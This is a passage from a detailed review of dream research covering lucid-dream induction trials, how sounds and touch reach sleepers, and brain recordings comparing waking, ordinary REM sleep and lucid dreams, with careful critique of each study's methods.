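| Carrying out intentions promptly | 2.43 | 3.43 | 2.49 |
| Planning | 2.81 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Concentrating | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

The dreamers felt as free in lucid dreams as they did awake, and quicker to act on their intentions, but they planned hardly more than in ordinary dreams. Dresler and colleagues suggest that lucid dreamers have little need to plan because they know that the obstacles are not real. If so, the low score does not mean that they are unable to plan. The equal scores for concentration are more surprising, because researchers often describe dreamers as unable to stay on a subject. However, ten people's ratings of their own minds are weak evidence, and people may not notice when their attention has wandered.

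How far these findings apply to ordinary dreams depends on the ability being tested. The findings on eye movements seem to apply. One of LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo's participants dreamt of practising the thumb task in the laboratory without realising he was dreaming, and his eyes moved as smoothly as in the lucid trials.

Calculation may occasionally carry over into non-lucid dreams too. A German participant in the 2021 study correctly answered "5 minus 2" without any sign of lucidity. The dreamer recalled lying in bed in the sleep laboratory and solving sums, and said, "I am not aware that I am dreaming." A lamp in the dream was beeping, which the real lamp could not do. The dreamer knew where they were and what they had to do, but not that they were asleep. One correct answer in 379 attempts could be luck, but the dreamer remembered answering "3", which matches the recording.

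These experiments cannot show how well ordinary dreamers check whether they are dreaming, because lucid dreamers already know that they are. Most participants were also practised at lucid dreaming or chosen because they remembered their dreams well, and such people may think more clearly than other people in all their dreams.

### Training people to notice that they are dreaming

If people can learn to recognise that they are dreaming, their usual failure to do so is not a fixed limit of the sleeping brain. To bring about this recognition, researchers have tried drugs, electrical stimulation, mental exercises and cues during sleep. In a common exercise called the reality check, people regularly ask themselves during the day whether they are dreaming, hoping to ask the same question in a dream. Targeted lucidity reactivation pairs a sound or light with an alert, self-observing state of mind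 before sleep, then repeats the cue during sleep.

Northwestern University's *Study shows pre-sleep training coupled with sensory cues can trigger lucid dreaming* (2024) describes a home version that uses a phone app. According to PsyPost's *Lucid dreaming app triples users' awareness in dreams, study finds*, participants in the first experiment averaged 0.74 lucid dreams per week before the study and 2.11 during a week with the app. They reported their own dreams each morning, and people hoping for lucid dreams may be more likely to describe a dream as lucid.

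The three-laboratory study of sensory cues avoided that problem by requiring eye signals. Its preprint, *Highly effective verified lucid dream induction using combined cognitive-sensory training* (Jafarzadeh Esfahani, Salvesen and colleagues, 2024), describes a plan to test 60 healthy adults in the Netherlands, Italy and Canada who had all had at least one lucid dream. Each participant came for two morning naps. Before each nap, they spent half an hour moving their attention between sight, hearing and touch while a headband gave them flashes, sounds and vibrations. The headband repeated these cues in REM sleep during one of the naps, and participants did not know which one it would be.

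The preprint gave results for the first 40 people, from the Dutch and Italian laboratories. Of the 20 Dutch participants, 65% had a signal-verified lucid dream in at least one nap, as did 45% of the 20 Italian participants. Across both groups, 16 people had such a dream in the nap with cues and 10 in the nap without. The researchers took this as a sign that cues help start lucid dreams as well as prolong them.

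The full results did not confirm those of the first part. HuffPost Greece reports that just over half of the 60 participants gave the signal while asleep, but that cues during REM sleep did not make lucid dreams more likely. The cues did roughly double the time between the first and last signal. The overall success rate is striking because a quarter of the participants normally had fewer than one lucid dream a year.

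It is less clear what produced the lucidity. Everyone had the training before both naps, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have become lucid without it. The longer lucid dreams may also reflect the instructions, because the researchers had told participants to signal when they noticed a cue as well as when they were lucid. Cues could therefore have prompted later signals from people who would have stayed lucid just as long without them.

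Live Science's *Neuroscientists reveal method to train people to have lucid dreams* describes a 2026 trial at the University of Trento that gave students strange events to question while they were awake. The students could not recall a lucid dream from the past three years. Twice a week for a month, one group meditated and then entered virtual-reality scenes, where they did a reality check each time objects broke the laws of physics or the setting suddenly changed. A second group did reality checks without virtual reality, and a third did them in realistic virtual scenes.

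The first group reported lucid dreams four times as often as the second and over eight times as often as the third. This suggests virtual reality alone was not responsible. But only the first group meditated, so the trial cannot separate the effect of meditation from that of the dream-like scenes. The three groups had 38 people in total, so a few lucid dreams could also change the ratios considerably.

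The study measured its outcomes with diaries and questionnaires and had no eye signals to confirm them. The first group had the most lucid dreams but recalled the fewest dreams overall. Daniel Morris, a dream researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested that this group may have been less motivated to record ordinary dreams. The Trento team is now running a follow-up without the meditation.

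## How far the outside world reaches a sleeping person

Flashes and sounds meant to prompt lucid dreams can only work if they reach the sleeper. Researchers measure sensory disconnection by how strong a stimulus must be to wake someone, how the brain responds to it, whether the sleeper reacts, and whether the stimulus appears in a dream. These measures often give different results. For example, a sleeper's brain may respond almost normally to a word that the sleeper doesn't answer or remember.

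REM sleep is the most puzzling case, because people are hard to wake from it despite its wake-like brain waves and vivid dreams. In their 2010 review *Dreaming and the brain*, Yuval Nir and Giulio Tononi discuss several explanations. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, may block incoming signals, or the cortex may fail to pass them on. The sleeper's attention may turn inwards. The sleeping brain may also lack a chemical needed for awareness of the outside world.

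### Where a sound gets lost

Signals from a sound travel from the ear through the brainstem and thalamus to the primary auditory cortex, then to areas that analyse speech and music. If the thalamus blocked these signals during sleep, little would reach the cortex.

In *Reduced neural feedback signaling despite robust neuron and gamma auditory responses* (2022), Hayat, Marmelshtein and colleagues studied how the brain responds to sound during wakefulness and sleep in 13 people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Over eight nights and six naps, a bedside speaker quietly played clicks, tones, words and music while the patients were awake and asleep. The researchers recorded 713 single cells or small groups of cells, 55 of which responded to the sounds.

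During NREM sleep, these cells responded about 28% less strongly than during waking. The drop was only 15% in the primary auditory cortex, which could have been chance, but 40% beyond it. In REM sleep the overall drop was 17%, though only two patients were measured. Most of the signal evidently got through the thalamus. The larger drop beyond the primary auditory cortex fits the idea that the cortex passes on less during sleep. *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep*, which linked the weakening of responses to the hierarchy of language processing, is also consistent with this idea.

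Sleep changed another response to sound much more. When a waking person hears a sound, rhythmic activity at 10–30 Hz normally falls in the brain areas that respond to it. This fall was 43% or 82% smaller in NREM sleep, depending on the type of electrode, and about 65% smaller in REM sleep. Hayat and colleagues take the fall as a sign of feedback, the signals that later stages of processing send back to earlier ones. They suggest that the sleeping brain still passes signals from a sound on to later stages, but that without feedback the person does not become aware of it.

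This may be the best available explanation of why a nearly normal response in the auditory cortex does not lead to hearing. It also fits REM sleep, when people are conscious of a dream but not of the bedroom. However, the researchers inferred the feedback from a rhythm that other studies have linked to it. They could not tell where the feedback would come from or isolate the activity of the cortical layers that send it.

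Averages also don't show how much the response to sound varies during sleep. Muller, Filipchuk and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Layer 2/3 Cortical Sound Processing in Slow Wave Sleep*, tracked large groups of cells in the auditory cortex of mice. Slow-wave sleep weakened the average response to sounds but preserved its pattern. The response varied from moment to moment, from fully intact to absent. If human sleep is similar, sounds may reach a sleeper only for brief periods.

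### Competition from the dream

Koroma, Lacaux and colleagues (2020), in *Sleepers Selectively Suppress Informative Inputs during Rapid Eye Movements*, asked whether activity inside the brain crowds out outside input. Eighteen people took a morning nap while hearing a story in one ear and speech with normal grammar but invented words in the other. They were told to attend to the story. The researchers used EEG to reconstruct the changing loudness of each stream. A closer match between the reconstruction and the actual sound meant that the brain was following that stream more closely.

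In REM sleep as a whole, the brain followed the story better than the nonsense, though by a smaller margin than in waking. Around isolated eye movements, it followed the story less well than the nonsense for about four seconds, starting before the eyes moved, while its response to the nonsense stayed about the same. In periods with bursts of eye movements, it did not follow either one clearly better.

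This result is further evidence against a closed gate in the thalamus, which would have kept out both streams. Koroma and colleagues propose that meaningful speech competes with the dream and that the brain suppresses the speech when the dream is most active. The timing supports this, but they used eye movements as a stand-in for dreaming, and people also dream when their eyes are still. Following the loudness of a story also does not show that the sleeper understands it.

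*Formation and suppression of acoustic memories during human sleep* provides some independent support. Sleepers could learn to recognise new noises played repeatedly during REM sleep, mainly in the stretches without bursts of eye movements. They could also learn in light NREM sleep, but deep NREM sleep suppressed learning. Competition with a vivid dream is a less natural explanation for deep sleep, because people report dreams less often from this stage and slow waves interrupt the activity of the cortex. Disconnection may therefore have different causes in different stages.

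Brain chemistry may also affect how far outside stimuli reach a sleeping person. Some people with narcolepsy have attacks of cataplexy, in which their muscles suddenly go slack but they remain aware of their surroundings. Nir and Tononi report that during cataplexy, dogs' brain chemistry is much like that of REM sleep, except that histamine stays at its waking level. They suggest that histamine may help outside stimuli enter experience. They base this hypothesis on a comparison between dogs and people, and call for tests of it.

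### Answering words while asleep

Some sleepers do more than register a sound. *Working Memory Is Partially Preserved during Sleep* found that in N2 and REM sleep, the brain responds differently to sentences with senseless endings than to sentences that make sense. This requires the brain to remember some of how the sentence began. Background noise disrupted the response more during sleep than during waking, which suggests that the sleeping brain retained less.

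In *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain*, people classified spoken words as real or invented by responding with the left or right hand, and the task continued after they fell asleep. The researchers looked for the brain activity that precedes a hand movement, because a sleeper might prepare the right answer without moving. To make sure sleepers were not just repeating learned responses, the researchers played some words only after N2 sleep had begun.

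Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli reveal transient periods*, obtained visible answers through the facial muscles, which lose less tone in sleep than limb muscles. Participants were told to smile three times for a real word and frown three times for an invented one, or the reverse. Twenty-one healthy people took one long nap, and 27 people with narcolepsy took five short ones. Minutes with words alternated with minutes of silence, which showed how often people moved their faces unprompted. The table gives the share of occasions on which they responded, correctly or not.

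| State | Healthy, words | Healthy, silence | Narcolepsy, words | Narcolepsy, silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 78.8% | 1.5% | 86.1% | 2.1% |
| N1 | 22.2% | 1.5% | 64.2% | 1.7% |
| N2 | 4.7% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 2.2% |
| N3 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| REM, not lucid | 6.5% | 2.2% | 34.2% | 1.4% |
| REM, lucid | – | – | 52.7% | 6.0% |

In healthy people, words raised the response rate in N2 and REM sleep by only three or four percentage points. But when they did respond in N2 sleep, they were typically right about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They gave too few answers in REM sleep for the researchers to measure accuracy. People with narcolepsy were right about 73% of the time in non-lucid REM sleep.

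The researchers excluded any response that came with a brief awakening, and the remaining recordings looked like sleep. Sleepers were more likely to respond when their brain activity had been faster and more complex in the second before the word. This supports the idea that sleepers can respond to the outside world for brief periods. Türker and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the brain may have been awake during these periods, as may also have happened when lucid dreamers answered sums.

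Correct answers do not show that sleepers consciously heard the words. None of the healthy participants remembered doing the task in their sleep. When people with narcolepsy responded at least once during a nap, they remembered doing the task after 76% of naps in which they had been lucid and 16% of naps in which they had not. Those who did not remember may have answered without awareness, or been aware of the words and forgotten them.

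Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How sleeping minds decide*, used answers from this kind of task to model sleepers' decisions as a build-up of evidence until there is enough to respond. In N1 sleep, people identified real words about as well as when awake but did worse with invented ones. In lucid REM sleep, people with narcolepsy gathered evidence more slowly and needed more of it before answering. Xia and colleagues call this a strategic adaptation, though the model cannot show that anyone chose it. Dividing attention between a dream and a voice might produce the same pattern.

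### What gets into dreams

A sound may affect the brain without affecting the dream. In one experiment, Allan Rechtschaffen and David Foulkes showed pictures to people sleeping with their eyes taped open, and none of the pictures appeared in their dreams. According to Nir and Tononi, sprays of water, pressure on the limbs and meaningful words are more likely to enter dreams. In 1958, William Dement and Edward Wolpert reported dreams with water in them after wetting sleepers' skin, and pressure from blood-pressure cuffs has led to dreams of strange shoes.

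Bodily needs can also affect dreams. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade* describes another of Dement and Wolpert's experiments, in which people went without fluids before sleeping. Five of their 15 REM dreams had thirst-related content. It is hard to say how many of those five were due to thirst without knowing how often drinks and water appear in other people's dreams.

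Published rates of incorporation, or how often a stimulus appears in a dream, range from 0% to 90%. In *Investigating the transfer of physical stimuli to the dreamed body*, Peters, Poehlmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this range to small samples, differing methods and a frequent lack of controls. They compared three kinds of stimulation with sham periods in which the devices stayed on the body but did nothing. Twenty-four people spent four nights in a laboratory in Bern. During REM sleep they received two-second bursts of electricity that bent a finger, vibration at the wrist, or a weak current behind the ears that made them feel they were swaying.

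None of the three kinds of stimulation had a statistically significant effect. Balance featured in 10% of dreams after the swaying current and 12% after the sham. Arm sensations were more common after real stimulation, but the numbers were small. They appeared in 27% of dreams (three dreams) after the electrical bursts and 12% (also three) after the sham. For the vibration, the figures were 14% (two dreams) and 4% (one dream).

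Wearing a device that vibrates, or expecting it to vibrate, may be enough to make someone dream of vibration. One participant dreamt of a vibrating microphone during a sham period, when the device was not vibrating. Another dreamt that an Apple Watch was vibrating, which looks like a clear case of incorporation but may have had the same cause. Earlier studies without a sham condition would have counted both dreams as incorporations.

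With only 45 dreams after real stimulation, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also left out 45 reports from people who had woken during the stimulation. They had to do this to study sleep, but excluding them may have removed cases in which the stimulus had the strongest effect.

### Why stimuli arrive in disguise

When stimuli do enter dreams, they often appear in a changed form. Ralph Berger played sleepers the names of people who mattered to them, and the names tended to enter dreams as similar-sounding words or as things the sleeper associated with them. *Effect of external stimuli on dreams, assessed with Q-methodology* (2014) also describes water, odours and sounds as entering dreams either directly or in disguised form.

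This probably happens because the brain interprets a sound by what is already going on. Waking people do this too, and may mistake a car backfiring for a firework on New Year's Eve. In the kitchen dream, a phone fit the scene and an alarm clock did not, so the woman heard a phone. If sleep weakens feedback between areas of the cortex, the sound may also lose the detail that would have corrected her. This explanation fits the examples, but nobody has yet tested whether changing the dream scene changes what a sleeper hears.

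Incorporation rates are also unreliable because a stimulus can appear in a dream in disguised form. If a vibration can become an earthquake or a sudden change of scene, a judge looking for it can find it in almost any dream. Stricter scoring counts fewer coincidences but misses real effects.

### Paralysis and acted-out dreams

Sleep limits movement as well as perception of the outside world. But the paralysis of REM sleep is incomplete, and muscles still twitch. Peters and colleagues cite evidence that facial muscles reflect emotional expressions in dreams and that heart rate and breathing often change with events in the dream.

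The paralysis fails in people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who act out their dreams. Cats seem to do the same when damage affects parts of the brainstem that control movement. Nir and Tononi think the disorder suggests that waking, REM sleep and NREM sleep can overlap. It also suggests that the brain sends commands to move during ordinary dreams, and that the paralysis stops them from reaching the muscles.

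Because of this paralysis, a sleeper's stillness is poor evidence that they are cut off from the outside world. Earlier researchers who asked sleepers to respond with their hands got answers only at sleep onset, and concluded that people don't respond in deeper sleep. Some of those sleepers may have heard and decided on a response but been unable to move.

### Sealed off or weakly tied to the body

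Sleepers have sorted words by smiling and frowning, so some outside stimulation does get through. This contradicts Nir and Tononi's description of a brain that is cut off from its environment and creates a whole world of experience by itself, if "cut off" means that nothing gets through. The weaker claim, that little of a dream's content comes from current stimulation, is much harder to refute. The Bern results and the unseen pictures are both consistent with it.

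Windt argues that dreams are weakly embodied, meaning that the real body and the dream still affect each other, though less than the body and experience do in waking life. Eye movements, breathing and the movements of patients who act out their dreams all show dreams affecting the body. The evidence that the body affects dreams is weaker. It relies more on striking examples, and the best-controlled test did not find the effect.

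Some apparent links between dreams and the body may really be links to the parts of the brain that represent the body. Peters and colleagues cite a study in which an electrical current applied over the motor cortex on both sides of the head reduced movement in dreams without changing sensations of touch or balance. A dreamed body could therefore depend on the motor cortex without depending on the limbs. Windt seems right that a connection exists, but "weakly" allows for almost any effect above zero. To test this view properly, researchers would need to show that stronger or better-timed stimulation changes dreams more than a sham does.

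### Sensing the world and checking it

A waking person who hears ringing can turn towards it, pick up the phone and find that the sound comes from somewhere else. They can discover their mistake by acting because what they sense next depends on the real room. The woman in the kitchen also looked for the phone, but what she experienced as she searched was still part of the dream.

The ability to move cannot fully explain the difference between waking and dreaming. People having a cataplectic attack remain aware of the room even though they can barely move. Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder keep dreaming while they move their arms and legs, and the dream guides those movements. These cases suggest that awareness of the world depends first on sensory input having its normal effect on experience, and that action mainly helps people correct what they have misunderstood. The comparison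 is imperfect, because someone in a cataplectic attack was awake beforehand and already knew where they were.

A sleeping person can take in a question and answer it without knowing that they are dreaming, as did the German participant who correctly answered "5 minus 2".

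## Brain activity in waking, ordinary dreams and lucid dreams

Brain recordings might show what that participant was missing, but the answer depends on which states researchers compare. Waking and REM sleep differ in sensory connection, movement and brain chemistry as well as in state awareness, so any of these could explain a difference between their recordings. Researchers can better isolate a single feature by comparing moments within one sleep stage, such as REM sleep with and without lucidity.

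### Where blood flows in REM sleep

In the 1990s, researchers used positron emission tomography (PET) to compare REM sleep with waking. They injected volunteers with weakly radioactive water and measured how much of it reached each part of the brain, because more active areas usually receive more blood. Each scan combines about a minute of activity, so PET cannot follow the events of a dream.

Pierre Maquet and colleagues published one of the best-known studies in 1996, and Allen Braun and colleagues published another in 1997. The table gives the main findings as summarised in *The cognitive neuroscience of lucid dreaming* (Baird, Mota-Rolim and Dresler, 2019), which also includes a 1998 study of vision by Braun's group.

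| Area | Blood flow in REM sleep | What researchers link it to |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | Higher | Emotion |
| Medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex | Higher | Emotion |
| Higher visual areas | Higher | Seeing objects and scenes |
| Anterior prefrontal cortex | Lower | Reflecting on one's own thoughts |
| Inferior parietal cortex and precuneus | Lower | Thinking about oneself, remembering events, feeling in control of one's acts |

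This pattern seems to match dreams that are vivid and emotional but uncritical. Hobson and others therefore proposed that dreamers lack insight because their prefrontal and parietal areas are less active.

The match between brain activity and dream experience is weaker than it looks, because each of these areas takes part in many activities. Increased blood flow in the amygdala does not show that a sleeper was afraid, and Domhoff finds emotions relatively absent from dreams. The scans also compared whole states, so they could not show whether a sleeper who questioned the dream had a more active prefrontal cortex than one who accepted it.

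### The chemistry of REM sleep

While a person is awake, small groups of cells deep in the brain release acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine across the cortex. In deep sleep, levels of all four fall. In REM sleep, acetylcholine returns to roughly its waking level, but the cells that release noradrenaline and serotonin almost stop firing. Most of this evidence comes from animals.

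In Hobson's chemical account of dreaming, acetylcholine keeps the cortex active enough for vivid experience, while a shortage of noradrenaline and serotonin weakens attention, memory and judgement. This is plausible because noradrenaline helps waking people stay alert and attentive. But lucid dreamers regain insight while still in REM sleep. If their noradrenaline stays low, then low noradrenaline is not enough to prevent insight. It is hard to find out whether it does stay low, because measuring it directly would mean putting a probe into the brain.

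### Following a magnetic pulse through the cortex

In 2005, Marcello Massimini and colleagues tested how well areas of the sleeping cortex communicate. They held a magnetic coil against the scalp, gave a brief pulse that made the cells underneath fire, and recorded the response with EEG. In waking people, the response travelled to distant areas over about 300 milliseconds. In NREM sleep, it started out stronger but stayed near the coil and soon died away. The group later found that in REM sleep the response spread much as it does in waking.

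Adenauer Casali and colleagues turned this method into a single score in 2013, which they called the perturbational complexity index. They calculated it as follows:

1. They gave many pulses and averaged the EEG responses.
2. They estimated which parts of the cortex responded at each moment and recorded the result as a grid of ones and zeros.
3. They compressed the grid, much as a computer compresses a file.
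4. They adjusted the compressed length for the share of ones in the grid, which gave a score between 0 and 1.

A brain response scores high only if it is both widespread and varied, because a response that is confined to one spot or identical everywhere compresses well. Healthy waking people scored between 0.44 and 0.67, and people in NREM sleep scored between 0.18 and 0.28. In a later study, people who reported dreams after REM sleep scored above 0.31, the researchers' cut-off for separating conscious from unconscious people.

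By this measure, a dreamer in REM sleep is closer to a waking person than to someone in deep (N3) sleep. The index seems to track whether a person is having an experience, not whether the experience is of the real world or whether the person knows what state they are in. This interpretation needs some caution because people recall an experience after about half of awakenings from N3 sleep, and a score averaged over many pulses may not represent every moment of that stage.

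### Dreaming compared with no experience

In a 2017 study, Francesca Siclari, Giulio Tononi and colleagues looked for signs of dreaming within a single stage of sleep. They recorded sleepers' EEG with 256 electrodes, woke them repeatedly and asked what had last been going through their minds. The first experiment included 32 people, and the second included seven people trained in giving such reports. The researchers then compared the EEG from just before awakenings when people reported an experience with the EEG from just before awakenings when they reported none.

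When people woken from either NREM or REM sleep reported an experience, they had shown less slow-wave activity over the back of the cortex than when they reported none. During a slow wave, large numbers of neurons briefly stop firing together, which interrupts their effect on one another. Siclari and colleagues named this region at the back of the cortex the posterior hot zone. It includes the precuneus, one of the areas with low blood flow in REM sleep. The two findings are compatible because an area can be less active than in waking but more active than in dreamless sleep.

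The researchers also monitored this region during NREM sleep and predicted with about 87% accuracy whether people would report an experience on waking. But they woke people when activity there became unusually high or low, so they would probably have been less accurate if they had woken people at random moments.

*The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary from 2020, argues that the result is not reliable because some later studies using repeated awakenings partly confirmed it and others did not. In one of them, Wong and colleagues had one team collect the recordings and another analyse them without knowing which awakenings had produced a dream. They found no significant difference in the strength of brain waves at any frequency. Stucky also cites a recent review that found no consensus on which brain activity marks dreaming.

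Wong and colleagues' later EEG classifiers also could not reliably detect whether a particular sleeper was dreaming, so the posterior hot zone is still only a promising candidate for a marker of dreaming. Some people who report no experience may have forgotten a dream, so researchers may be comparing remembered dreams with a mixture of forgotten dreams and dreamless sleep. Activity at the back of the cortex might help people remember a dream, whether or not dreaming requires it.

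### Brain damage that ends dreaming

Brain damage can show which areas a person needs in order to dream, while scans and EEG show which activity accompanies dreaming. In the 1990s, the neuropsychologist Mark Solms asked several hundred neurological patients whether their dreams had changed. Those who no longer reported dreams usually had damage near the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes. Fewer had damage to connections deep in the lower, middle part of the frontal lobes, which surgeons also cut in some lobotomies. Damage to the outer side of the prefrontal cortex did not stop dreaming.

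The posterior damage fits Siclari's hot zone, and *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* also links the loss of dreaming to damage in part of the parietal lobe. The frontal cases show that areas outside the hot zone can matter for dreaming too, perhaps because it needs some motivation or interest.

Cases of brain damage show that dreaming and REM sleep can each occur without the other. Mutz and Javadi note that damage to the forebrain can end dreaming while REM sleep continues, and that damage to the brainstem can prevent REM sleep in people who still report dreams. PET scans taken during REM sleep may therefore show brain activity that has little to do with dreaming.

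Someone who says after a stroke that they no longer dream may have lost only the ability to recall dreams. Strokes also seldom damage just one brain area, so it is hard to tell which part of the damage caused the change.

### Early recordings of lucid dreams

Comparing lucid with ordinary REM sleep should help researchers isolate the effect of knowing that one is dreaming. Baird and colleagues reviewed EEG studies by groups led by Ogilvie, Holzinger, Voss and Dodet, and each group had reached a different result.

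| Study | Lucid dream recordings | Change compared with ordinary REM sleep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogilvie, 1978 | 2 stretches of sleep | More 8–12 Hz activity | One electrode, and later studies did not confirm it |
| Holzinger, 2006 | 16 dreams from 6 people | More 13–19 Hz activity over the parietal lobes | Only four electrodes |
| Voss, 2009 | 3 people | More activity around 40 Hz over the sides of the frontal lobes | Possible signals from eye muscles |
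| Dodet, 2014 | 14 dreams from 7 people with narcolepsy | Less slow activity at the front and centre | No parietal electrodes |

The best-known result is Voss's finding that activity around 40 Hz increases over the frontal lobes during lucid dreams. This activity often accompanies attention and conscious perception in waking people, so the increase seemed to show part of the brain returning to a waking state. According to *Awake or Sleeping?*, the finding led Voss and colleagues to propose that lucid dreaming is a mixture of waking and REM sleep.

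Eye movements offer a simpler explanation for most of this signal. When the eyes jump, the muscles that move them produce a tiny electrical spike, which nearby electrodes can pick up as fast brain activity. Lucid dreamers tend to move their eyes more than ordinary dreamers, so they produce more of these spikes. Voss and colleagues tried to correct for eye movements, but Baird and colleagues explain that the correction could not fully remove the spikes near the eyes. In a later study, Baird's group cleaned the recordings more thoroughly and found that the spikes could account for the 40 Hz result. Dodet's group had also failed to find the 40 Hz result in people with narcolepsy.

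Lucidity may still affect fast frontal activity, since the muscle signals could hide a small change in the brain. But the 2009 result should no longer count as evidence that frontal activity becomes more like waking activity in a lucid dream.

In the 1980s, LaBerge and colleagues found that lucid dreams tend to come in active stretches of REM sleep, with more eye movements, a faster heart rate and faster breathing. This also affects all these comparisons, because a researcher who compares a lucid dream with an average stretch of REM sleep may be measuring that activity as well as insight. A fairer comparison would use ordinary REM sleep with just as many eye movements.

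### One lucid dreamer in a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, so eye muscle activity is not mistaken for brain activity, as it can be in EEG. fMRI also locates brain activity much more precisely than EEG. But participants have to fall asleep, become lucid and give a signal inside a loud, cramped scanner.

In 2012, Martin Dresler and colleagues reported two signal-verified lucid dreams recorded in this way, both from the same person. Compared with ordinary REM sleep, activity increased in the anterior prefrontal cortex, the parietal lobes including the precuneus, and visual areas in the occipital and temporal lobes. Several of these frontal and parietal areas had low blood flow in the PET studies. The extra visual activity was less expected, though some people say that a dream becomes clearer when they become lucid.

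The dreamer also had to clench each hand in turn and signal each switch with eye movements. The researchers corrected for the clenching, but remembering the instructions and paying attention to the task could still have increased frontal and parietal activity. An ordinary dreamer following a plan might have shown some of the same increase.

The most direct evidence that frontal areas become more active in lucid dreams comes from an fMRI study of one person. It was still the only fMRI study of lucid dreaming itself, according to De Pisapia, Taskiran and colleagues (2026) in *Lucid Dreaming Frequency Associated With Grey–White Matter Networks*. Nobody yet knows whether the same pattern would appear in a group.

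### The largest set of recordings

Lucid dreams are rare in the laboratory, so Demirel, Gott and colleagues combined EEG recordings from the Netherlands, Germany, Brazil and the United States for *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming*. The study, published in a journal in 2025, was the largest of its kind at the time. It included 26 people, one of whom supplied 13 nights, about 30% of the recordings.

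The exact number of recordings is unclear. The 2024 preprint lists 56 from the different laboratories and 16 exclusions, which should leave 40, but it gives the final number as 44. Dolan (2025), in *Lucid dreaming sparks complex brain connectivity rarely seen in sleep*, gives 43 for the published version. These small discrepancies make it harder to tell which recordings each analysis used.

The researchers removed eye-muscle spikes with a new procedure, then compared each lucid dream with relaxed waking and with ordinary REM sleep from earlier and later in the same session. At the six electrodes common to all recordings, lucid and ordinary REM sleep did not differ significantly in any frequency band. Waking differed from lucid REM sleep in four of the six bands. These results support the view that people who signal from lucid dreams are asleep, although they cannot rule out brief or local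 waking activity.

Nineteen recordings used enough electrodes for a more detailed analysis. Lucid dreams showed less 4–8 Hz activity in some areas of the scalp than ordinary REM sleep did. The researchers also estimated where in the cortex the signals came from, but these estimates are much less certain than an fMRI location. Many different patterns of activity inside the brain can produce the same signals at the scalp, and the researchers used a standard model of the head because they did not have a scan of each person's brain.

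Activity at 12–30 Hz was weaker in lucid dreams in parts of the right side of the brain, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. The reduction appeared with both methods of estimation, but not in exactly the same areas. Demirel and colleagues suggest that this reduction might help people reconsider whether what they see is real. But Holzinger's group had found more activity at 13–19 Hz over the parietal lobes, so the direction of the change is uncertain.

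The 8–12 Hz rhythms of different brain areas were also more closely coordinated in lucid dreams. This difference was clearest when compared with REM sleep from earlier in the session, so it could partly reflect how long people had been asleep.

Another change was in activity at 30–36 Hz, which rose from about two seconds before the first eye signal until seven seconds after it began. The estimated sources included the right precuneus, which had also been more active in Dresler's lucid dreamer. The rise may reflect people recognising that they were dreaming, but it may also reflect preparing and making a deliberate eye movement, because the two happened at nearly the same time in every recording. The researchers attribute a further increase at 36–45 Hz over the left frontal lobe mainly to the eyes.

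The researchers began without specific predictions and tested many frequencies, areas and methods, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance. They also had no reports of the ordinary dreams, so they compared lucid dreams with REM sleep that they assumed contained ordinary dreams. The two kinds of dream may also have differed in how vivid or exciting they were.

The preprint gives weaker support than Dolan suggests for the claim that brain signals were more complex in lucid dreams than in ordinary REM sleep. On a measure based on how well the EEG signal compresses, waking scored 0.126, lucid dreams 0.117 and the two periods of ordinary REM sleep 0.113 and 0.114. The difference between lucid dreams and ordinary REM sleep was not statistically significant. These scores cannot be compared with Casali's index, because the researchers measured ongoing activity without giving a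 magnetic pulse.

The differences may be small partly because recognising a dream takes only a moment. In BrainFacts' *The Fascinating Neuroscience of Lucid Dreaming*, Dresler explains that the dreamer soon pays less attention to this realisation and more to the dream. Brain activity averaged over a whole lucid dream would then mostly reflect the dream rather than the realisation. Baird and colleagues recommend studying the moment of realisation separately from the longer period that follows, when a person may have better access to memories and more control over what they do.

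### The brains of frequent lucid dreamers

In 2015, Elisa Filevich and colleagues compared brain structure in people with high and low scores on a dream-lucidity questionnaire. The high scorers had more grey matter in several areas, including the frontal pole at the very front of the brain. Two frontal areas that differed in size between the groups were also more active when people monitored their own thoughts while awake.

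This links lucidity to a waking ability to observe one's thoughts, but the high scorers were not necessarily frequent lucid dreamers, and the questionnaire also measured other features of dreams. In a later study, Baird and colleagues compared frequent lucid dreamers with other people and found no significant differences in brain structure. While resting awake, however, the frequent lucid dreamers had stronger connections between the left anterior prefrontal cortex and areas where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

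De Pisapia and colleagues looked for larger patterns in the brains of 15 men and 15 women in Italy, using a computer method to divide grey and white matter into 13 pairs of networks. One pair and one other grey-matter network varied with how often people said they had lucid dreams. Together, these networks covered parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, the cerebellum and visual areas. How often people recalled ordinary dreams was related to two different white-matter networks.

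A result spread over so much of the brain is not specific to the prefrontal cortex. Thirty people is also a small sample for so many possible networks, and the researchers did not check whether the results held in a separate group. The degrees of freedom given for the main statistical tests would fit 40 participants, not 30, which suggests a reporting error. Even if the associations are real, they cannot show whether certain brain features make lucid dreaming more likely or whether practising it changes the brain.

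### Stimulation and drugs

Experiments that change the sleeping brain can test causes more directly. In 2014, Voss and colleagues passed weak alternating currents through the front and sides of the heads of 27 people in REM sleep, then woke them and asked them to rate their dreams. By the researchers' criterion, 77% of dreams were lucid after stimulation at 40 Hz and 58% after stimulation at 25 Hz.

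These figures are weaker evidence of lucid dreaming than they seem, because the researchers classed a dream as lucid if people gave higher than usual ratings for insight or for seeing themselves from outside. They did not require an eye signal, and average insight ratings remained low. Stimulation may have made dreams slightly more reflective without leading people to realise that they were dreaming.

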